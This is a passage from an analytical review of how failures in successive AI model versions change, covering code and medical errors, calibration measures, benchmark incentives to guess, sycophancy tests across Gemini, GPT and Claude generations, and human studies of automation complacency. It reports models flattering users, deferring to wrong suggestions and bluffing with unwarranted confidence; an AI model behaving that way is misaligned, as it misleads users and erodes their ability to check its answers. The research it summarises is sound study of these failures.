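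This pattern varied by task and model. When the task was to complete real code that used PyTorch, both kinds of error fell by about three-quarters between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5. On the naming task, real but wrong names fell more than invented ones between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, by 53% against 37%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented more calls than Sonnet 4 when completing PyTorch code, 11.8% against 7.7%.

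Where invention does fall fastest, the errors that remain are harder to catch. A program that calls a nonexistent function normally stops with an error message when it reaches that line. A program that calls the wrong real function may run without complaint and return a wrong result. Suppose that programmers miss 10% of invented names and 60% of real but wrong ones. With the figures in the table, they would miss 23% of GPT-4.1's errors and 37% of GPT-5.5's. The acceptance rate has risen by more than half, and no programmer has become more trusting or less careful. Someone who measured only the acceptance rate could easily mistake this for a trust effect. (The number of missed errors still falls, from 9.0 to 5.5 per hundred questions.)

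In medicine, too, the most obvious errors declined the most. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*, Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in October 2025 and nine newer ones in June 2026. Each model played the doctor in ten fictional cases of stroke and related conditions, in Japanese and without web search. A neurosurgeon played the patient and scored the conversations.

| Type of error | October 2025 | June 2026 | Fall |
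|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 41 | 4 | 90% |
| Loops and self-completed responses | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| Hallucinations | 27 | 6 | 78% |
| Critical mistakes | 14 | 3 | 79% |

A critical mistake is one that could directly threaten the patient's life. Masuda and colleagues stress that three critical mistakes remained in 2026 despite the large reduction in what they call surface-level errors. But critical mistakes fell by almost exactly the same proportion as hallucinations. The share of critical mistakes among all the errors in the table rose from 15% to 23%, mainly because typing errors and loops had nearly disappeared.

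The types of critical mistake also changed. Eight of the 14 in 2025 were omitted checks, such as proposing a clot-dissolving drug without looking at the patient's blood tests. None of the three in 2026 was an omission of this kind. Two of them gave the Western dose of the same drug, which differs from the dose used in Japan, and two models had made that mistake in 2025 as well. Wu and colleagues found that omissions cause most severe errors in medical advice, so it is unexpected that the omissions disappeared while the factual error remained, although three mistakes are far too few to support a conclusion.

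The 2025 and 2026 groups also contain different models. Two Claude models with no recorded errors appear only in the 2026 group, which makes the improvement look larger. Four product lines (GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi) had a model in each group. All four improved their overall scores, and their critical mistakes fell from six to two, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the improvement. However, each model was run only once, and the neurosurgeon knew which model was answering. One of the newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had no hallucinations, typing errors or loops, but still chose emergency surgery for a patient who had little need for it.

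### What gets called a factual error

By one count, factual errors are already a small share of model failures. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sampled about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 sets of test questions. A language model labeled the first major mistake in each failure, then grouped the labels into 17 categories. The most common category was leaving out something the task required (15.6% of failures), followed by misreading the task (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%). Factual error ranked eighth, at 5.7%.

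That position depends heavily on how the categories are defined. Another category, "incorrect identification", covers answers that mislabel objects, concepts or entities, and many people would call those factual errors too. Merging the two categories gives 14.7%, enough for second place. In *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues argue more generally that published categories reflect how finely a researcher chooses to divide the failures, and that nobody can measure the underlying failure modes directly.

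Ashury-Tahan and colleagues accept much of this, calling their categories "inherently soft". If a model writes that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, it may have the fact wrong or may have confused two molecules. They also rebuilt the list with a smaller labelling model and a sample half the size. Only about half of the original categories had a match in the new list, and factual error did not.

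The figures also vary with the test. The paper introducing MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, attributes 35% of GPT-4o's errors to a lack of specific knowledge, based on sorting them by hand. In ErrorAtlas, factual errors account for 3% of failures on MMLU-Pro and two other hard tests combined. Some of the gap is probably because one of the other two tests is pure mathematics and the models differ. Much of the rest may be due to labeling, since a wrong answer in chemistry can count as missing knowledge or as bad reasoning.

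Even the number of categories depends partly on how many failures there are to sort. Arbuzov and colleagues assume, as a working rule, that the number of kinds of failure found in a given domain is at most

$$A + \sigma \ln T$$

where $T$ is the number of failures examined, $A$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is about 1.85 on their cautious estimate. If the limit is close to the real number, this gives a rough check on ProbeLLM's clusters. At its usual 100 questions per benchmark, GPT-3.5 would have produced about 301 failures and GPT-5.2 about 114. The smaller pile alone would then account for about two missing kinds, and ProbeLLM found 11 fewer. Most of the drop therefore needs another explanation, although the rule is only an approximation and changing the question writer was enough to double GPT-5.2's clusters.

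### Complaints from users

User complaints might reveal problems that benchmarks miss because nobody thought to test for them. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 705 failures that people reported on the code-sharing site GitHub when running or adapting the open models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. For the first generation of Qwen, 59.6% of the reports were about crashes and 20.8% were about models that ran but behaved wrongly. The share about wrong behaviour rose to 40.1% for Qwen2.5, and from 14.0% for Llama 2 to 29.4% for Llama 3.

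Complaints about wrong behaviour roughly doubled as a share of reports for both Qwen and Llama, but their number rose only for Qwen. Qwen's two generations drew almost the same number of reports, so the number of these complaints also nearly doubled. Reports about Llama fell by 68% overall, so complaints about wrong behaviour fell by about a third even as their share doubled. The totals also depend on how many people used each model and how many of them reported problems.

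Neither trend is much evidence about false answers. The people who file these reports are mostly struggling to get software to run, and more than half of the wrong-behaviour cases came from the user's settings or from incompatible software around the model. Yu and colleagues also found their cases by searching for words such as "crash", "error" and "incorrect". People who believe a false answer or enjoy being flattered have no reason to write those words. The reports end in April 2025.

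### Answering more questions

A model can also make fewer factual errors by declining to answer. The number of errors per question is

$$\text{share of questions attempted} \times \text{error rate on attempted questions}$$

and the two factors can move in opposite directions. Suppose an old model declines 30 out of 100 questions about the news and gets 14 of the other 70 wrong. Its successor answers all 100. It gets 7 of the original 70 wrong, along with 9 of the 30 that the old model declined, which were harder. On the questions that both models answered, the error rate has halved, and on all attempted questions it has fallen from 20% to 16%. But users now receive 16 false answers instead of 14.

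Total harm depends on the number of false answers, but whether checking is worthwhile depends on the error rate among attempted questions. If checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 18%, users should stop checking answers when they switch from the old model to the new one, even though the new one gives more false answers.

A model can also make fewer errors just by answering fewer questions. One that declines half of all questions at random makes half as many errors, but the answers it gives are no more accurate. Declining also carries risks, because people who get no answer may guess or do nothing, and doing nothing was the riskiest course in Wu and colleagues' medical cases.

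In ProbeLLM, any output the grader cannot confirm as correct counts as a failure, including a refusal, so newer models cannot have lowered their error rates by declining more often. However, if GPT-3.5 declined often, some of its 75% error rate consisted of refusals, and false statements fell by less than the averages imply. LibEvoBench has no separate category for declining. ErrorAtlas counts unjustified refusals as failures, and these make up 1.4% of its failures. None of the three gives credit for a justified "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

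These studies do not track how often successive models declined to answer or examine false claims in answers about current news. The distinction between declining and answering is likely to matter most for news, because web search lets a model attempt questions about events after its training. Search can also replace one kind of factual error with another. A model that would have invented a casualty figure may instead copy a false one from a web page and link to the page, which makes the figure look checked.

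### Why these tests cannot rank the failures

Benchmark questions usually do not come from a user who has already made up their mind, so nearly all the false answers in these tests are factual errors in the sense used here, not attempts to agree with the user. Graders who mark only the content give hesitant and confident wrong answers the same score, and a test without human participants cannot measure how much anyone's beliefs changed. None of ErrorAtlas's 17 categories is for deference, overconfidence or persuasion.

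The ranking depends on the ratio of harm from deference to harm from factual errors, and the tests therefore provide evidence only about factual errors. If factual errors had fallen everywhere from 75% to 29%, as they did in ProbeLLM, while deference stayed equally common, this ratio would have grown 2.6-fold with no change in acceptance or in the loss per error. Deference would also have had to fall by about 60% to keep the ratio the same.

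## Overconfidence and deference in successive model versions

It is hard to tell whether overconfidence and deference have become rarer as fast as factual errors, because developers rarely publish the measurements. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included charts comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no such measurements in the reports on later major models, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who each chose their own models and questions.

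### Two measures of overconfidence

To measure overconfidence, researchers usually ask a model to give a probability with each answer, then check how often the answers are right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

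Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average stated probability, and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of them that are right. The *Brier score* works answer by answer:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability stated for answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is perfect on both measures. Squaring makes confident errors expensive, so a wrong answer stated at 90% adds 0.81 to the sum, while one stated at 50% adds 0.25.

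Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 60 of 100 questions right. Its successor also states 90% confidence in every answer but gets 88 right. A rival also gets 88 right, but it states 97.5% confidence in 80 of its answers, of which 78 are right, and 50% in the other 20, of which 10 are right.

| Model | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | Average confidence in wrong answers |
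|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Successor | 88 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 90% |
| Rival | 88 | 0 | 0.07 | 58% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 30 points to 2, so on average the successor is barely overconfident. But it states each of its 12 remaining errors with 90% confidence, just as the old model did with its 40. Overconfidence has therefore almost vanished if measured by the average gap, fallen exactly as fast as errors if measured by the number of confident errors, and stayed the same if measured by the confidence given to each error.

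Users need a small gap, but they also need confidence that drops when the model is wrong. Suppose a user loses 100 points for each uncaught error and 15 for each check, and a check catches any error. A user who believes the stated confidence then checks only answers below 85%. With the old model, this user checks nothing and loses 4,000 points over the 100 answers, although checking them all would have lost only 1,500. With the successor, the user again checks nothing and loses 1,200, which is now better than checking everything. They can't reduce this loss further, because nothing distinguishes the 12 wrong answers from the 88 right ones. With the rival, they lose 300 points by checking the 20 doubtful answers and 200 from two errors they miss, for a total of 500.

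The Brier score reflects both properties, but it also falls when a model gets more answers right. The successor's score is two-thirds lower than the old model's, although the successor is no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A lower Brier score in a newer model is therefore weak evidence of better calibration unless accuracy stayed the same.

### Why training encourages guessing

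In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 70% sure the painkiller limit is four tablets can expect 0.7 points from answering and none from admitting doubt. Even if it is only 5% sure, answering scores better on average. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers who tune models to do well on these tests also train them to guess.

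Kalai and colleagues propose to deduct points for wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from giving it. This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so the model that is 70% sure would lose two points on average by answering and should say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties. If only a few specialised hallucination tests did, a model that never bluffed would still rank below its rivals everywhere else.

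This argument is better at explaining why a model answers at all than why it sounds certain. A multiple-choice test that records only a letter rewards neither hedging nor sounding certain. Human preferences may provide the incentive to sound certain. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work finding that reward models, the systems that score a language model's replies during training, often favoured confident replies whether or not they were right.

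Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On MMLU's academic questions, post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 percentage points, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.158. Qwen3 30B's accuracy, for example, rose from 81.4% to 83.2%, while its ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.137. The same training can therefore reduce factual errors and increase overconfidence. Developers post-trained earlier versions too, so this result doesn't show that each new version is more overconfident than the last.

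According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models encode a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right, but their stated confidence follows a separate and almost unrelated internal signal. Steering the stated confidence towards the internal estimate greatly reduced calibration error. If this works in commercial models, developers could reduce overconfidence without waiting for the models to become more accurate.

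Hu and colleagues treat overconfidence as one of four kinds of miscalibration. A model can also fail to follow probabilities it has been given. For example, GPT-4o answers "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. The other two kinds are producing a narrower range of answers than a question allows and misjudging whether it can do a task. They class sycophancy with overconfidence about facts because a model that defers to a user puts too much confidence in the user's answer and too little in its own.

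If that is right, one might expect overconfidence and deference to rise and fall together, and a better-calibrated model to be less deferential. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were, on average, 16 to 27 points less confident in an answer when the user had supplied it than when the same answer appeared as their own. That is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to overrate what users believe. However, rating an answer is a different task from replying to the person who suggested it, and a model might rate the user's answer poorly but still agree with it in its reply.

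### Calibration in newer models

Hu and colleagues reject the view that calibration will improve by itself as models become more capable, citing research by Cao and colleagues in which larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. That research examined the probabilities models assign to text as they generate it. Larger models do tend to be better calibrated when they state their confidence in words or numbers, which is what users see.

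*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that someone could hardly know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of about 0.19, and five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) score, 0.103, and in every family the larger model of a generation beat the smaller one.

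ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated. This rests on a single small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367 and did worse than Google's previous generation. That is a worse score than the imaginary model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time. The two best models were also among the newest, so the results are compatible with steady improvement in flagship models and none in cheap ones.

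A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right, with a Brier score of 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right, but its Brier score was only slightly better. Since the volunteer made many more mistakes, their confidence must have indicated much more reliably which answers were wrong. This is a sample of one person, but the comparison shows how much a model's accuracy can contribute to its Brier score.

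Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 14 models in June 2026 and five new releases about four weeks later. They showed each model 198 portraits, one at a time, and asked whether each was a real photograph or AI-generated and how confident the model was. In June, average confidence exceeded accuracy by up to 29 points. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was 87.5% confident on average and 58.3% accurate. In July, the gap ranged from 5.7 points of underconfidence, for Claude Fable 5, to 3.3 points of overconfidence, for GPT-5.6 Luna.

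Much of this difference comes from the choice of models. The three most overconfident models in June came from Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, none of which had a model in the July group. OpenAI's June flagship, GPT-5.5, was already underconfident by 6.8 points. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was overconfident by 0.1 points, so its calibration was better but its overconfidence had not fallen.

The models made clearer progress in telling right answers from wrong ones. The best June model was 7.8 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and most of the others showed almost no difference. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the gap was between 8.5 and 12.4 points. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's figures imply that it was about 85% confident, on average, in its wrong answers, which in practice is not far from a hypothetical model that states 90% every time. The models' wording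 was even less useful for spotting errors. Each model wrote a sentence explaining every verdict, and Kim and colleagues found essentially no expressions of uncertainty in 3,738 explanations. The prompt asked for a separate confidence rating, so the models had less reason to hedge in the explanation, but people who use chatbots normally see sentences and no rating.

A model from the same line did far worse at predicting whether it could solve mathematics problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (August 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13, mostly because these were already solved or badly posed. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved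 nine, a rate of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

The stated chances were still useful for choosing between problems. The model solved three of the eight problems it rated at 80–89%, but only two of the 42 it rated at 50–59%. In random pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher rating about 71% of the time.

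Because the model listed only problems it rated at 50% or more, the results don't show how it rates problems it considers harder. The gap is still a calibration error, since a calibrated model would solve about 60% of the problems to which it gives a 60% chance. Predicting the outcome of weeks of research is also a different task from judging a finished answer. A person might well be more accurate about whether a portrait is fake than about whether they will finish a proof.

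If overconfidence is worst on questions at the limit of a model's ability, it will decline on a fixed benchmark simply because the questions become easier for each new model. Users who move on to harder questions as the models improve might see no decline.

How researchers ask models for their confidence also affects the comparison. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a prompting method on models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source. The method improved calibration in nearly all of them. It also made older models less accurate, but not recent flagship models. Newer models may therefore be capable of better calibration than they show when asked a question directly.

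### How tests detect deference

The usual test for deference asks the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong answer suggested by the user. Deference is the difference:

$$\text{accuracy when asked neutrally} - \text{accuracy after a wrong suggestion}$$

Models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, so counting every changed answer overstates deference. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tests eleven models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, therefore pairs each test conversation with a control that differs only in the user's line. This pairing applies the rule for separating deference from factual error by cause.

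*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) simulated a student asking five OpenAI models for help with 14,042 MMLU questions. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, lost up to 15 percentage points of accuracy when the student mentioned a wrong answer and gained about as much when the student mentioned the right one. In one example, it initially gave the right answer, B, a probability of 63.7%. When the student asked whether the answer was C, the probability of B fell to 1% and that of C rose from 20.7% to 98.9%. The hint made the model wrong and much more certain, so deference and overconfidence can occur in the same answer.

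GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were equally accurate, at 84%, when the student suggested no answer. But GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released nearly a year later, deferred to the student more often. In 6.2% of cases it switched to an answer the student had mentioned, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o. Random variation doesn't seem to explain this, because GPT-4.1 switched to answers the student had *not* mentioned less often than GPT-4o did. Some of the switches were corrections, since the student was sometimes right.

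GPT-4.1-nano switched to the student's answer in 18.8% of cases. Arvin notes that OpenAI sometimes uses small models for people who don't pay for ChatGPT, so tests of flagship models alone may make deference look rarer than it is for many users.

Arvin also found that users' suggestions had little effect on GPT-4.1-nano when it already considered them nearly certain or nearly impossible. This is a reason to expect models to defer less to users about facts as they learn more, since they will be unsure of fewer answers.

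But better reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from being misled by a user. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight models 20 probability problems with counterintuitive answers, testing each model with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then added a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe, which alone reduced accuracy by an average of 11% relative to each model's normal score. Adding a fallacious argument the researchers wrote reduced it by 7%. Using a mistaken argument that another model had produced for the same problem reduced it by 34%.

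A model's normal score was only weakly related to how well it resisted the arguments. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the problems but were highly vulnerable to arguments generated by other models. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. Avena and colleagues compared drops in percentage points, which is somewhat unfair to strong models because a higher starting score can drop by more points. With 20 problems, a single answer changes a score by five points.

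The largest drop may not reflect deference in the ordinary sense either. A bare "I think it's six" gives a model no new evidence, but a model that gives in to a plausible argument may have failed to find the flaw in it. Users can increasingly supply such arguments by pasting one chatbot's answer into another.

### Deference from one version to the next

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports the longest comparison within one company's models. Keough collected 8,830 replies from eight models across three generations of Google's Gemini, using 350 prompts that invited the model to accept a false premise, approve of bad behaviour or praise the user. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic validation). Some prompts came with added instructions to put truth before agreement.

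| Average sycophancy score | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 1.43 | 1.83 | 1.48 |
| No added instructions | 1.90 | 2.64 | 2.01 |
| Flash model only, demands for praise, no added instructions | 2.77 | 3.66 | 2.64 |

Deference rose sharply in Gemini 2.5, then fell almost to its original level in the next generation. Comparing only two consecutive generations would have shown either a growing problem or rapid progress, depending on which two were chosen. OpenAI had a similar setback in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much.

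The added instructions made more difference than the choice of model generation. A short paragraph telling the model to correct false premises reduced the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, and from 3.27 to 1.28 in replies to demands for praise. A company can therefore change how deferential its chatbot is without releasing a new model, and tests of the model without added instructions may not match what people encounter in the product.

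Keough worked alone and used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview as the judge, although it was also one of the eight models tested and received the lowest score. Keough found no sign that the judge favoured its own generation overall, and the rise in Gemini 2.5 appeared every time the scoring was repeated. But the human check was weak because the five raters included Keough and three family members. The rise and fall are more believable than the exact scores.

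Larger models may be better at resisting false claims but no better at resisting a user's wish for approval. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, choose between two replies to each of 420 prompts. In one prompt, a manager wondered whether to give a good review to a colleague who had done poor work during a divorce. One reply recommended honest feedback and separate support, and the other praised the manager's empathy and endorsed the good review. Pandey and colleagues report that the bias towards flattering replies increased with model size, whereas Arvin found the strongest deference in the smallest models.

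Both results could be right. A model that knows more facts is harder for a student to talk out of the correct answer, but those facts don't determine whether it should encourage the manager. However, the twelve models came from many companies, so they differed in much more than size. A choice between two prepared replies is also easy to score but harder to interpret, because a model might choose the flattering reply and never write anything like it.

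Anthropic's own figures show a modest drop in sycophancy from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) takes them from the company's documentation for Opus 5.5, which defines sycophancy as excessive praise, agreement or contrition that nobody asked for. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average score fell from 1.77 to 1.60 across about 4,000 automated investigations of each model, a 22% drop in the amount above the minimum score of 1. Averages this low could still include a few very sycophantic conversations, and they don't show how often either model gave up a right answer under pressure.

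The broadest evidence on the trend comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which examined 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. An AI judge counted the considerations for and against the user's position in each model's first reply. On average, every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, and newer models were no more one-sided than older ones. Measures of agreement and flattery also showed no significant trend.

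This is evidence against steady growth in deference, but it gives no sign that deference has fallen along with factual errors. It suggests uneven progress when taken with the rise and fall in Gemini, the setback from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and the small gain in Claude. Deference's share of failures may well have grown through the composition effect, but it isn't clear by how much. A count of supporting considerations measures how one-sided a reply is, not how often the model tells a mistaken user they are right.

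## Experiments on people supervising reliable machines

A trust effect, unlike the composition effect, requires people to catch a smaller share of a machine's failures as the machine becomes more reliable. Psychologists began testing this in flight simulators decades before chatbots existed. They typically varied how often an automatic system failed and counted how many failures people noticed.

### Constant reliability in the cockpit

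In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a computer in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

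After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose system's reliability kept changing. The comparison was between constant and changing reliability, and some of the constant systems were consistently unreliable, so the result doesn't show that better machines make people careless. People also became complacent only when they had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference. Someone who consults a chatbot at work is probably more like the people with other tasks, since they are usually trying to get something else done.

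Reliability did matter in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007). In two studies, people flew by hand while watching several simulated aircraft displays for failures, including a single automation failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Monitoring also got worse as they gained experience and when the displays were harder to read.

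Of the cockpit experiments, this one is the most relevant to the popular worry about AI, because it measured trust as well as monitoring. But reliability changed both trust and monitoring, and the same pattern would appear if people had learned that looking was usually a waste of time, regardless of how much they trusted the machine.

### A single failure after a long run of successes

People supervising a more accurate machine wait longer for a failure and may never see one. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), people had to notice a single automation failure in a 30-minute session. Those who also had to steer and manage fuel while monitoring the engines were more likely to notice a failure in the first ten minutes than one in the last ten. Those who only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods. People doing a simple visual watching task also got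 worse over time, so boredom, rather than trust in the machine, may explain some of the decline.

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation's only mistakes were one miss, which 34% of people noticed, and one false alarm, which 67% noticed. No group used a less reliable machine, so we can't tell from these figures whether near-perfect reliability caused the poor detection.

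Afterwards, trust fell among people who caught the failures and rose among people who didn't, presumably because an unnoticed failure looks like another success. If this also happens with chatbots, the failures that are hardest to spot reduce trust the least. For example, a user may trust a chatbot more after it wrongly agrees with them.

The gap between misses and false alarms also appears in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), where 96 people overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a miss gives people nothing to look at and reject. The nearest thing to a miss in a chatbot's answer is an omission. Omissions accounted for most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' medical cases, so it matters a great deal if people are also worse at catching them.

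### Experiments in which reliability mattered less

In Foroughi and colleagues' experiment, each person watched three displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and caught about the same share of failures on each. Eye tracking showed that people divided their attention almost equally among the displays, and Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people by default trust such a system as a whole. The result seems to contradict Bailey and Scerbo, but it may not, because someone who trusts the system as a whole will treat all three displays alike, however much its overall reliability affects them.

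A chatbot may be excellent on capital cities and poor on drug doses. A user with a single opinion of its reliability will check both kinds of answer equally often, so better answers about capitals could lead the user to check doses less often.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by testing each reliability level on different people. The 193 participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions, with help from a decision aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. People who had the better aid trusted it more, with an average rating of 3.14 out of 5 compared with 2.30, and made correct decisions about three seconds faster. But the two groups did not differ significantly overall in how often they rejected wrong advice.

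A difference did appear among people who saw the more detailed of two explanations of the aid's reasoning. They accepted 35% of the wrong advice from the more reliable aid, compared with 24% from the less reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues had expected the detailed explanation to protect people from this.

Even so, the better aid probably led to fewer bad decisions of this kind. It gave inaccurate information on 10% of missions, and the other aid did so on 35%. If wrong recommendations fell in the same proportion, people using the better aid acted on fewer than half as many of them.

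How much people trust automation does not reliably predict how well they catch its failures. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated air traffic with automation that handled 24 of 30 conflicts between aircraft and failed on the other six. The students rated their trust every three minutes. After reporting higher trust than their own average, they resolved more of the conflicts that the automation missed. But an earlier experiment by the same group linked rising trust to slower reactions to such failures.

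In the 2025 experiment, the machine was equally reliable for every participant, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a machine improves. Perhaps people report more trust when they feel in control of the task.

### How people react to a failure they notice

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) studied people in charge of a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault. People could usually verify the diagnosis by clicking to reveal two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds. In earlier studies of this kind, 21% to 75% of people followed a wrong diagnosis. They generally hadn't checked all the readings needed to verify it, and incomplete checking was more common among people who had never seen the aid fail.

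Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people more strongly than a run of correct diagnoses did. That should limit complacency, since one blunder that a user notices could outweigh many good answers, but the benefit may not last. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect, which nothing drew attention to. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but the drop is large. People were also often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's outcome did not correct this.

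People also take time to adjust when an AI becomes less reliable. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), people's performance fell sharply when the quality of the AI's help dropped partway through a task, then only partly recovered. In a separate task about art, misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 34%. Accuracy fell less in dermatology, from 51% to 44%, although the people and the tasks both differed.

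Suspicion also had a drawback in the art task. People who did better when the AI misled them tended to do worse when it was right. A user who responds to a chatbot's blunder by distrusting everything it produces will avoid some errors but also reject some correct answers.

### When errors become rare

People are bad at finding rare things even when they have no machine to rely on. As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. Researchers have observed this *prevalence effect* in radiology and airport baggage screening, among other tasks.

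Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew what proportion would be cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies the more common answer and most individual answers about cancerous cells were wrong.

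Some of this is sensible, because if nearly all cells are healthy, a doubtful one probably is too. But a field experiment by Epping and colleagues shows that people also respond to a frequency unrelated to the images they are labelling. They recruited 290 people through DiagnosUs, an app on which users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In every group, 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. A third of all the images gave feedback, and the researchers set the proportion of these that showed cancerous cells at either 20% or 50%.

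When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. When 50% did, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms. The images that needed labels were equally likely to show a cancerous cell in both cases, so the difference came from how often people had recently been shown one. Yin and colleagues suggested planting errors for reviewers to find in order to improve incentives. This result adds another reason, which is that planted errors would keep reviewers used to finding something.

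*Flow-by-Flow* infers from the prevalence effect that checking very accurate AI output can take more work as errors get rarer. Finding each error may well take more work, but that doesn't mean more errors get through. If the number of wrong answers halves, people miss more errors in total only if the share they miss more than doubles. In Epping and colleagues' figures, a 51% miss rate at 10% prevalence leaves about five missed cells per 100 images, while a miss rate of 35–40% at 20% prevalence leaves seven or eight. Different people produced these two results, so the comparison is only an illustration.

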